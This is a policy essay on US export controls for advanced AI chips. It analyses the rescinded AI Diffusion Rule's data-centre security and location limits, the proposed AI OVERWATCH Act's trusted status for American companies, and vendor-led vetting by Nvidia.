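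Approved operators of both kinds needed permission to train the most advanced closed AI models outside the close allies, or to rent chips for such training to companies based outside those countries. They could still rent chips for inference. An approved operator could probably have served INF Tech for most purposes, as long as the work did not help a Chinese military body or fall under another prohibition. In this respect the scheme was more permissive than § 744.24, which covers inference as well as training once the volume is large enough.

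### The security standard

The rewritten programme was far stricter about security. A data centre had to meet nine controls in addition to those of FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to be able to detect tampering with the chips and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them.

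Some of these rules protected AI models as well as hardware. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on machines that held no other organisation's data. They also had to limit how fast information could leave. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for this kind of theft.

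The personnel rules required an escort for anyone entering the data centre who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau. Former employees of companies from those places needed extra vetting.

BIS also required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no ties, including joint research, to foreign military and intelligence bodies restricted under the EAR. They had to report shares held by, and loans from, companies in D:5 countries or Macau. For an operator whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a close ally, BIS exempted investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. A $1 million stake gives nobody influence over a large cloud company, so operators would have had to trace many harmless shareholders. But the rule would have revealed the kind of ownership that was hard to see at Aolani.

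Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the baseline security duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A large American cloud company already had experience with many of these duties, but a new neocloud in South-East Asia would probably have had to redo its procedures and perhaps rebuild its facility.

### Limits on where the chips could go

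A universal operator could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside the close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The percentages applied to all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

Take an operator with 10 billion TPP, equal to about 632,000 H100s:

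25% of 10 billion = 2.5 billion TPP, or about 158,000 H100s, outside the close allies

7% of 10 billion = 700 million TPP, or about 44,000 H100s, in any one country there

Three countries filled to the maximum would hold 2.1 billion TPP, so the operator would need a fourth country to use its full 25%. The other 7.5 billion would have to be in the United States or the allied countries. An American operator would have to keep at least 5 billion of that in the United States.

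Once the operator reached its limit in one country, it could expand there only if it also expanded elsewhere. The limit was 7 per cent of its total TPP, so to add 70 million TPP in Malaysia, about 4,400 H100s, it would have to raise its total by 1 billion and install the other 930 million in other countries. A hyperscaler building on several continents might do that anyway, but the limit would stop a company that was growing only in Malaysia.

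National operators instead had a fixed cap on the computing power each company could install in a country, which was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. The cap rose by 316.5 million a quarter until early 2026 and then by 791.25 million a quarter, reaching 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The 2027 cap was more than six times the basic allocation for an entire country, so governments would have had good reason to help their companies qualify.

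At first, the operator with 10 billion TPP would have had slightly more room in Malaysia under universal status than under national status. By the last quarter of 2026, the national cap would have been 4.273 billion TPP, about six times the operator's universal limit of 700 million. By then, only a company with over 61 billion TPP in total would have been allowed more in a single country under universal status. Companies from the close allies were also eligible for national status, so a medium-sized British operator with one large project in Malaysia might have preferred it.

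These limits had little to do with how trustworthy an operator was. A company with excellent security and customer checks could not place a larger share of its chips in Malaysia than one that had barely qualified. The limits are easier to defend as insurance, because they would have limited the damage if BIS had approved the wrong company. They would also have kept most of the world's advanced computing power in the United States and allied countries, whatever the quality of data centres elsewhere.

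### Why BIS dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. Officials in the administration that took office in January objected to the whole scheme. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* quotes their complaint that it "stifled American innovation".

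They also complained that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks. The list of close allies left out Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. A government that had agreed to defend the United States might reasonably resent a limit on how many American chips its companies could buy.

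Industry objected too. Chip designers were the most visible opponents, but National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes lobbying by other companies with data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India. They disliked the limits on computing power in those countries and on what the data centres could do.

Most of these objections concerned the ranking of countries and the limits on quantity. Someone who accepts them can still want BIS to examine an operator's security and customers before it receives chips without further licences. The October 2024 programme did that without percentage limits, and it applied only where exporters already needed a licence. Its supporters can fairly argue that the reasons the Diffusion Rule failed do not count against vetting. It is harder for them to answer the point that operators worldwide will want the status only if licences are required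 worldwide, which was one reason the rule was unpopular.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, stating then that it had never enforced it. The text had nonetheless remained in the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the guidelines for universal and national operators on 26 August 2026, more than fifteen months after BIS had disowned them. During that time, a company wanting trusted status could read detailed requirements without knowing whether meeting them would bring any benefit.

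### What is left of the programme

It is unclear whether the Data Center VEU survived the rescission. The January 2025 text had replaced much of the October 2024 text, so BIS could have restored the earlier version or abolished the status. BIS amended part 748, which contains the programme, but its summary of the November rule does not mention the programme. Morrison Foerster says the rescission covers "most of" the Diffusion Rule and names two things that BIS kept: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

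Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, reports that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from § 748.15, but elsewhere says only that BIS ended the programme's caps. The article is therefore weak evidence that operators can no longer apply. A company that wants to rely on the programme should first check the amended § 748.15.

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved an operator. BIS lists approved companies in a supplement to part 748, but the Diffusion Rule let an operator use its approval letter before its address appeared there, so the list might be out of date. BIS said it never enforced the rule, so an approval under the universal or national status is unlikely. It could have approved an operator under the original programme, but it had little more than three months before it rewrote the requirements, and the applicant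 would have needed the support of four departments and assurances from a foreign government.

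## Trusted status reserved for American companies

The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed by members of Congress, would create a trusted status that only American companies could hold. BIS could designate a company as a "trusted United States person", and the company could then install advanced chips in its own data centres in most of the world without a licence for each export. As of 8 December 2026 the proposal was not law. Congress was about to vote on a defence bill that contained other parts of the act, but it was unclear whether the bill still included the trusted status.

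### From first refusal to trusted status

The act builds on an earlier attempt to put American buyers first. In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), begins with a complaint that American companies were waiting months for chips while suppliers sold them to embargoed countries and those countries' close partners. To export to such a country, a seller would have had to show American buyers the terms, wait at least 15 business days and give preference to any who wanted the chips. The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering foreigners a better deal. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

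The licence requirement itself went much further, covering every country outside three groups on the EAR's list, which consist mostly of allies and members of international export-control arrangements. Indonesia is in none of these groups, and the September text had no exemption for American operators, so an American hyperscaler would have needed a licence to supply its own data centre in Jakarta, just as Indosat would have. A bill meant to favour American companies could therefore have slowed their expansion abroad, which helps explain the appeal of an exemption for the ones BIS trusts.

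In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. The act was in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes as noncontroversial. MeriTalk reported that the House and Senate then left the act out of the final agreement.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on 18 December 2025. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April 2026. Both bills are mainly about sales to China and a few other "countries of concern". BIS would have to require a licence for each of these sales and send Congress the application at least 30 days before approving it. The trusted status takes up one subsection of each bill.

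Mast's committee approved the House version on 21 January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). In *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee claimed broad support from "industry groups", but most of those it named are advocacy organisations, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted in July, describes significant opposition in the technology industry to this bill and two others on chips.

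### What the exemption would lift

A trusted company's chips would be exempt from the licence requirements in two sections of the EAR. Section 742.6 bases its requirements on the destination, and § 744.23 restricts exports for certain uses, chiefly supercomputers and chip manufacturing. To qualify under the US Senate bill, the chips must not be going to Macau, Hong Kong or a D:5 country, and they must remain under the "ownership and control" of the trusted company or its subsidiary once they are in operation.

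The ownership condition would exclude a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler rents chips owned by a neocloud, as Microsoft does with Nscale at Narvik. Exporters can generally send chips to Norway without a licence, so the exemption would make little difference there. But if the two companies did the same in Saudi Arabia, Nscale's chips would not qualify, even if BIS trusted Microsoft. Some kinds of financing could cause a similar problem. For example, an operator that leases chips from an investor might control them without owning them.

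Control is harder to define, and neither bill defines it. If an American company owned racks like Indosat's in Jakarta and rented them all to one customer for several years, BIS would have to decide whether the company still controlled them. The company would have a good claim if it could cut the customer off at any time, but not if it had given up that right by contract.

The condition also applies only once the chips are running. They can be diverted earlier, from a warehouse or on the way to the site, so BIS would need rules for storage and transport as well.

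Neither bill requires a trusted company to have its headquarters in the United States. Under the Export Control Reform Act, which both would amend, a company organised under American law is a United States person even if foreigners own it. A British neocloud might therefore apply through an American subsidiary. BIS could prevent this by adding a headquarters test, because the bills set only minimum requirements for its regulations.

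### The conditions for approval

BIS would have 90 days after enactment to consult the public and write the standards, in coordination with the other departments that review licences. Both bills would require most of the same conditions, but several are stricter in the Senate bill.

| | House, December 2025 | Senate, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded destinations | China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela | Hong Kong, Macau and all D:5 countries |
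| Security standards | Required | Required |
| Computing power outside the US | No more than half | No more than half |
| Ownership from countries of concern | At most 10% | At most 10% in aggregate |
| Know-your-customer standards | Not mentioned | Required |
| Annual audit or attestation | Security, location of chips and ownership | The same, plus customer checks |
| Extension of the programme | BIS must consider it for allies | BIS must consider it for certain countries in Group A |

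The change in destinations closed a gap in the House wording, which would have let a trusted company use the exemption to send chips to a D:5 country that was not on the list of six, such as Myanmar.

The company would have to establish "reasonable security standards" for its buildings, networks and remote access, and for the repair and disposal of chips. Repair and disposal matter because a faulty server may have to leave the site, and a chip that a hyperscaler no longer wants can still be valuable to someone in China. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS specified FedRAMP High and nine further controls. Under the bills, it could set equally strict standards or let each company decide what is reasonable.

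Under the House bill, companies from countries of concern could not hold more than 10% of a trusted company, directly or indirectly, but it is unclear whether this limit applies to each holder or to all of them together. If it applies to each holder, three Chinese investors could hold 9% each, or 27% in total. The senators removed most of the doubt by adding the word "aggregate". A company with the reported ownership of Aivres, whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, would probably fail under either reading.

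This limit does not apply to loans or revenue. An American neocloud could depend on ByteDance for most of its income, as Nscale reportedly did in 2025, and still pass the ownership test.

That makes the Senate's addition of know-your-customer standards important. Under the House version, a trusted company would need measures against "illicit" access to its chips, but INF Tech's access was lawful. A company could comply by guarding against hackers and smugglers, without ever asking who owned its customers. The Senate bill would require the standards to be "robust" but gives no detail. BIS would have to decide, for instance, whether a company must trace a customer's ultimate parent or look behind a reseller.

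The annual check could also be strict or lax, because both bills allow either an audit or an attestation. An outside auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own rules. With an attestation, the company only declares that it has complied. Prosecutors could act on a false declaration, but only after someone discovered that it was false.

The standards must also include a preference for chips and components from factories that support "the revival of semiconductor manufacturing in the United States". This condition is industrial policy and is unrelated to how well a company guards its chips. Neither bill makes it part of the annual check.

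Unlike the Data Center VEU, the bills do not require a customer list, half-yearly reports, visits by officials or an assurance from the host government, and they do not provide a procedure for withdrawing the status. BIS could add all of these by regulation. But if it required only what the bills do, a trusted company would tell the government less about its foreign data centres than an operator under the 2024 programme.

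### Keeping half the computing power at home

The majority rule would decide how useful the status is to many companies. A trusted company could not "transfer or install" a majority of its total TPP outside the United States. Suppose an American neocloud has 2,000 H100s at home and wants to install 5,000 in Saudi Arabia, where exporters need a licence:

United States: 2,000 × 15,832 = 31.7 million TPP

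Saudi Arabia: 5,000 × 15,832 = 79.2 million TPP

Share abroad: 79.2 ÷ (31.7 + 79.2) = 71%

This would break the rule. The company could install 2,000 H100s in Saudi Arabia, since exactly half is not a majority. After that, it would have to add one in the United States for each additional one abroad. To reach 5,000 in Saudi Arabia, it would need to install another 3,000 in the United States, whether or not it had American customers for them.

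Because newer chips count for more, the company's 2,000 H100s at home would support only 1,000 chips abroad with twice the TPP of an H100. If the company retired old chips at home, it might have to replace them before installing any more abroad, even though no chips had left the country.

Under the rule, a hyperscaler with 10 billion TPP could put 5 billion abroad, or about 316,000 H100s, all in one country. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the same operator to about 44,000 in any one country outside the close allies. The bills would therefore let a trusted company put about seven times as much in a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which makes it more important that BIS approves the right companies.

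### What the status would add to the November 2026 rule

The November rule already excludes companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia and three other countries, without requiring them to keep half their computing power at home or pass an annual check. An American company that operates only in those five countries and the United States would gain almost nothing by becoming a trusted United States person and would have good reason not to apply. The status would matter in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the exclusion does not apply. If Congress wanted its conditions to bind American operators in Malaysia too, it or BIS would have to end the exclusion.

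The exemption in both bills covers §§ 742.6 and 744.23 but not § 744.24, the new section on remote access. A trusted company would still be subject to the limit of 12,000,000 TPP on unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies, whether they became customers before or after the chips arrived.

A trusted company could install 5,000 H100s in Saudi Arabia for its American and Saudi customers without a licence under the two exempted sections. If it later rented 700 of them (11.1 million TPP) to a Chinese AI developer, it would still need no licence under § 744.24. If it rented out 800 (12.7 million TPP), it would have to apply to BIS like any other operator. The restrictions on military uses and on dealings with companies on the Entity List would apply whatever the number.

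The status would thus be worth most to operators with few or no Chinese customers. This is sensible, because BIS would save time on their orders and could still examine the rentals that worry it. The threshold also partly makes up for the House bill's lack of rules on customer checks, since an operator must know who its customers are to tell whether it has passed the threshold. But an operator that asked few questions might, in good faith, fail to recognise a Chinese company behind a reseller, so the Senate's know-your-customer standards would still be useful.

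*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported the release of the November rule on 16 November, more than six months after Banks introduced the Senate bill. The bill's drafters could not have listed a section that did not yet exist, so it would be wrong to assume that Congress planned this division of labour.

An exemption that depends on section numbers is also fragile. BIS has already confused exporters once by moving the requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to another section. If BIS moved a requirement out of § 742.6, trusted companies might lose part of their exemption without any decision by Congress. If it moved the remote-access requirement into § 744.23, those companies might be free to rent any amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

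### The defence bill for 2027

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act tried to pass it through the defence bill, the same way as the GAIN AI Act. In June 2026 Mast offered the House an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026) that contained the trusted status in the Senate's wording. On 14 July *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced that the act was in the Senate's defence bill.

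Both chambers then had trouble with the defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version in mid-July because of the war in Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

Negotiators published an agreed text on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released it in the names of its Republican chair and its senior Democrat, which suggests the agreement had more support than the July versions. In the House, Mike Rogers of Alabama sponsored it as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by that date, but the House could vote within the week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would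 then still need the Senate's approval and the President's signature.

The agreed bill gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the main purpose of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and includes a measure on tracking chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. BIS already requires such licences under § 744.24, but a law would make it harder for a later administration to drop the requirement.

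It is unclear from news reports whether the trusted status survived. Shepardson and Freifeld do not mention it, and neither did the Office of Senator Jim Banks when it listed the act's key provisions in July. These omissions are weak evidence that it was dropped, because an exemption for American cloud companies is a minor part of a bill about China and unlikely to appear in a press release. A stronger reason for doubt is that the negotiators and their colleagues had been rewriting the act. The July version limited the ban on the most powerful chips to 18 months, while the April version had set no end date. It also added a requirement that the Commerce Department certify that a sale would not facilitate unauthorised remote access.

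Companies can check whether the exemption survives, and which sections of the EAR it covers, in the text that the agreed bill would add to the Export Control Reform Act. Earlier versions put this text in a new section 1758A. If the President signed the bill at the end of December with the exemption as introduced, BIS would have until the end of March 2027 to write the standards, and no company could use the status until BIS had approved it under those standards.

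### Why limit it to American companies?

Supporters can argue that the US government has far more power over an American company than over a foreign one. It can demand documents from the company's headquarters, question its executives under oath and collect fines from assets that the company cannot easily move abroad. If Indosat ignored a promise to BIS, officials could refuse it further chips or blacklist it, but they would need Indonesia's help to search its offices. The same argument supports the majority rule, because a company that keeps half its computing power in the United States has substantial assets within reach of American courts.

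American companies usually have more to lose as well. A hyperscaler sells cloud services to US government departments and buys chips for dozens of data centres at home. It is unlikely to risk those sales and its chip supply for one profitable customer in South-East Asia.

The third argument is that an American company that owns and controls the chips can cut off a customer on the day Washington objects, whereas a foreign owner might refuse or its government might forbid it to. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* interprets the proposal this way, expecting that even when allies use the chips, "ownership, oversight, and strategic leverage remain permanently with the United States".

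These arguments are good on punishing misconduct but weaker on whether American companies will notice it. Nvidia is American, and no law required it to find out who would rent the Jakarta racks. Jurisdiction helps only if the company has a duty that officials can enforce, so the case for an American-only status depends heavily on how BIS writes the customer checks. The chips would also still be in a foreign country, where an American owner could disconnect its customers but could not stop the host government from entering the building.

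### Who would lose

Foreign operators could object that the status would give their American rivals an advantage unrelated to security. If a Saudi operator and an American hyperscaler were competing for a customer that needed 10,000 chips by the summer, the hyperscaler could promise a date as soon as Nvidia gave it one. The Saudi operator would also have to wait for BIS to decide on a licence, which might be refused. It could lose the contract even if it had better guards and stricter customer checks.

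Supporters can fairly reply that the Saudi operator would be no worse off in absolute terms, since it needs a licence now and would need one afterwards. It might even get a faster decision, because BIS would no longer spend time on the hyperscalers' applications. But customers choose between suppliers, and a delay that only one of them faces loses it business. The November rule already gives American companies such an advantage in five countries, so the bill would mainly extend it.

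The status would not help all American companies equally. A small cloud company with most of its chips in Texas could easily meet the majority rule, but one that specialises in data centres abroad might have to build at home to qualify. Audits, ownership checks and security staff also cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue. Hyperscalers already have large American data centres and compliance departments, and they can pay for chips without giving up ownership. The preamble to the GAIN AI Act expressed concern for small businesses and start-ups that could not get chips, but most of the benefit of this exemption would go to large companies.

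How much this matters depends on the regulations. For instance, BIS could accept simpler audits from small operators without weakening the checks on their customers. It could do much less about the majority rule, which both bills would write into law.

Host countries' main objection is dependence on the United States. They rely on it for chips under either system, but a local company that owns its chips can keep running them when BIS refuses to send more. If an American company owns them, the US government may be able to stop the service itself. That leverage makes the proposal attractive in Washington, but a government that wants to run its hospitals or tax office on AI might reasonably object to it, even if it trusts the present administration.

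Under the exemption, local companies can only be landlords for chips that belong to a trusted American company. The host country would get the construction work and some of the rent. Indosat could have hosted the Jakarta racks on those terms, but it would have given up the more profitable business of renting out computing power and the experience of running an AI data centre.

### Extending the status to allies

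Both bills partly answer the foreign objections by requiring BIS to "consider options for securely expanding" the exemption, to "allies of the United States" in the US House version and to "certain allied countries" in the Senate version. BIS would have no deadline and no obligation to act on its conclusions, so a British operator could not show a bank this clause as evidence that it would one day receive chips without a licence.

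The senators define an allied country as one in Country Group A of the EAR on 1 January 2026. The group includes the United Kingdom, so Nscale might benefit. It also includes Singapore, but BIS would presumably hesitate to relax the rules for Singaporean companies so soon after tightening them.

An extension would also require BIS to rethink the majority rule. Very few British companies would qualify if they had to keep half their computing power in the United States. BIS could let each company count chips in its home country or in any allied country, much as it did for companies from close allies in the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress would probably have to approve the change, or at least write a broader extension clause. The United States would also need the ally's help to inspect records and punish violations, because US jurisdiction would not be enough. Britain might well agree in return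 for easier access to chips.

Indonesia and Malaysia are not in Group A, so an extension on the Senate's terms would not cover Indosat or any other company based there.

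## The case for relying on vendors and the market

Nvidia already decides who gets its chips, and it has its own reasons not to supply smugglers. Someone who distrusts both licences and official approval might leave most of the vetting to companies like Nvidia. Congress and BIS would forbid certain countries, buyers and uses and punish violators, while chip makers and cloud companies would have to find out who they were dealing with.

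Vendors and cloud companies often know more about their customers than an official can learn from a licence application. A vendor may discuss a large order for months and hear about the site's power supply, the financing and the customers waiting for capacity. An experienced salesperson should be suspicious if a small company with no data centre orders 500 racks. A cloud company also knows who pays its bills and how heavily each tenant uses the machines. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that a global team at the company evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for warning signs (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

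Companies can also change their terms without consulting four departments. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia wanted foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. BIS did not announce its rule on remote access until nine days later, though Nvidia may have seen it coming.

Reputation gives vendors another reason to be careful. Nvidia needs the US government's goodwill to get export licences, and a cloud company that serves Chinese military suppliers could lose its Western customers and lenders. In November 2026, after news reports about a customer called Megaspeed, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls. It also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president for global intelligence. These changes are consistent with a concern for reputation,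 although Nvidia made them only after the news reports, 17 months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

### Screening, contracts, audits and refusal

Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. BIS asked for much the same in its 2024 programme for data centres. But BIS published its requirements and Nvidia has not, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when a list includes a subsidiary of ByteDance.

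A vendor can also write conditions into its contracts. According to the same report, Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. This condition may have a commercial purpose, but it could also expose a buyer whose data centre does not exist.

The 51% threshold is cruder. Nscale, which reportedly earned nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary, would have failed it. If Nvidia counted the whole company's revenue, Indosat would probably pass however many chips it rented to INF Tech, because most of its income comes from telecoms. Revenue share measures how much an operator depends on Chinese customers, whereas BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is based on how much computing power those customers get.

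Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. To control the rental in Jakarta, Nvidia would have had to make Aivres impose its terms on Indosat, and Indosat would have had to impose them on INF Tech.

Audit rights let the vendor check whether the buyer has kept its promises. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to make sure the chips are where they are allowed to be.

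The strongest private tool is refusing to supply an operator. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at about 90%, so an operator that Nvidia blocks has few other places to buy. Nvidia also loses little money by refusing while demand exceeds supply, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. If supply caught up, every refusal would mean a lost sale, and Nvidia would have more reason to sell to customers it had doubts about.

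Nvidia can block a buyer without giving reasons, which lets it act quickly but leaves an honest operator with no committee to appeal to. Nvidia may also have a stake in the decision. It owns shares in Nscale, for example, and would damage its own investment by cutting the company off.

### The Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. It described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

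Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 to help operators manage their machines. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, explains that the software is free, shows operators where their chips are around the world, monitors the chips' condition and uses cryptography to check for tampering. It estimates location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says these estimates are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

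Nvidia's description suggests that the operator holds the records and shows them to BIS in an audit. It is unclear whether Nvidia's staff can also see them, or whether BIS can see them without going through the operator. In May 2026 Nvidia promoted the software as a managed service, so some of the data probably passes through Nvidia's systems. Before signing, an operator should find out whether Nvidia can see its records, since Nvidia might also sell to or invest in its competitors.

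The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about three times the number in Aolani's order. The new requirement will add to that number, but it does not apply to American neoclouds, and Nvidia would have to decide whether a telecoms company like Indosat counts as a neocloud.

Fleet Intelligence is a tool against diversion. It would have shown Indosat's 32 racks in Jakarta, where they belonged, but nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that it identifies the tenant. The customer lists are therefore the more important of Nvidia's two new demands when the concern is remote access.

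Sellers can also be drawn to private checks because they might help with a government licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said he would gladly promise to use the Fleet Intelligence software if that helped his customers get approval.

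### When breaking the rules pays

An operator that cares only about money will comply if its expected loss from cheating is greater than its gain:

chance of detection × (fine + lost future business) > gain

Suppose an operator could make $50 million by secretly serving a forbidden customer and would pay a fine of $100 million if caught. (All the figures here are invented.) If the fine is the only penalty, the chance of detection must exceed:

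50 ÷ 100 = 50%

Now suppose that Nvidia would also stop supplying the operator, which would lose $400 million of future profit:

50 ÷ (100 + 400) = 10%

A fine alone would deter this operator only if inspectors caught more than half of all cheats, which few governments could do. If the operator also stood to lose its supply, inspectors would need to catch only a little over one in ten. This is the best reason to take discipline by vendors seriously, since a vendor can cut off supply without proving anything in court.

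The result depends heavily on how much future business the operator stands to lose. An operator that has filled its data centre and plans no more orders might lose only $25 million in future business, which raises the chance of detection needed to deter it to 40%. A shell company has no future business to lose. If a court could also seize only $20 million from it, the required chance would be 250%, so even certain detection would not deter it. Vendors therefore have the most influence over large companies that are still growing and the least over the buyers most likely to be fronts.

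The detection rate needed to deter cheating also rises with the gain from cheating. If the forbidden contract were worth $300 million, the threshold that counts lost business would rise from 10% to 60%. High black-market prices raise the threshold in the same way, and a vendor can offset this only by detecting more of the cheating.

The formula also assumes that detection always leads to punishment. An operator will give the penalty less weight if it expects vendors to overlook violations they find, or governments to take years to act on them.

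Any system that cuts off an operator's supply for misconduct has this advantage. BIS could impose the same $400 million loss by refusing licences or withdrawing trusted status. Supporters of the market approach therefore have to show that companies will detect more cheating than officials, or act on it more reliably.

It is doubtful that vendors would check their customers carefully, because a vendor earns money from the sale whether or not its customer cheats. A vendor that asks fewer questions is also less likely to learn something it would have to act on. US law discourages this to some extent by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, but a prosecutor still has to show what the vendor's staff were aware of.

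### Lost sales

Critics of heavy vetting also worry that buyers will go elsewhere. Mario Ottero of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity made this case against the AI OVERWATCH Act in *Say no to veto* (Washington Examiner, 26 March 2026). He writes that leading American chip makers earn about two thirds of their revenue abroad and use it to fund research, on which Nvidia spent more than $12 billion in 2025. If they lose foreign buyers, he argues, they will have less to spend on research and their technical lead will shrink. He adds that each condition Washington attaches makes other suppliers more attractive, and that even allies may redesign their systems to avoid American parts.

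In his December testimony, Huang also said that the United States is best served if the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A data centre that has trained its staff and written its software for Nvidia's chips is likely to buy more of them. If a Malaysian company tires of waiting for a licence and buys Huawei's chips, Nvidia might lose it as a customer for years.

Ottero was writing about a congressional veto that could end sales to China and other countries of concern. Vetting an operator in Malaysia threatens research budgets much less, because it usually delays a sale or moves it to another buyer. His revenue figure may also overstate the dependence on foreign data centres, because Nvidia sells to server builders, which can be in a different country from the data centre that finally uses the servers.

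The argument from lost sales also conflicts with the argument from refusal of supply, because they cannot both be strong for the same buyer. If Malaysian operators can easily switch to Huawei, a threat from Nvidia to cut them off will have little effect. If they cannot switch, the threat is strong, but they are also unlikely to abandon American chips over a few months of vetting. The threat could work on a company that trains advanced models and needs Nvidia's best chips, while lost sales are a greater risk with one that runs simple chatbots and could manage with other chips.

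Nvidia itself has moved away from arguing for light rules. In 2025 it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Banks as saying that the company spent $5 million on the campaign. By 30 November 2026 Nvidia was supporting legislation to strengthen the legal basis for BIS's remote-access rules. Three days later Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. He was under great pressure from Congress at the time, so these statements don't prove that he had changed his mind. But anyone who wants to leave vetting to the vendors now has to address the largest vendor's public statements to the contrary.

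### Lutnick's plan for American operators

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a compromise to a Senate appropriations subcommittee on 4 June 2025, three weeks after BIS said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. According to an account relayed in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025), he said allies could have American AI chips as long as approved American cloud and data-centre operators ran them. He mentioned Poland, whose prime minister had complained to him about the country's ranking under the old rule, but could not say when the new rule would appear.

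The plan relied on American cloud companies to control what happened on the chips, as supporters of the market approach would like, but the government would still have chosen the companies. Lutnick also wanted the chips to stay under American control abroad, which is a different aim from letting vendors sell to any foreign operator they trust.

BIS does not appear to have issued a general rule of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the exclusion for American companies in five countries under the November 2026 rule. It favours American operators, as Lutnick proposed, but does not require them to be approved. The idea of approving American operators appears in the AI OVERWATCH Act's "trusted United States person", though it is not clear that the bill's drafters took it from Lutnick.

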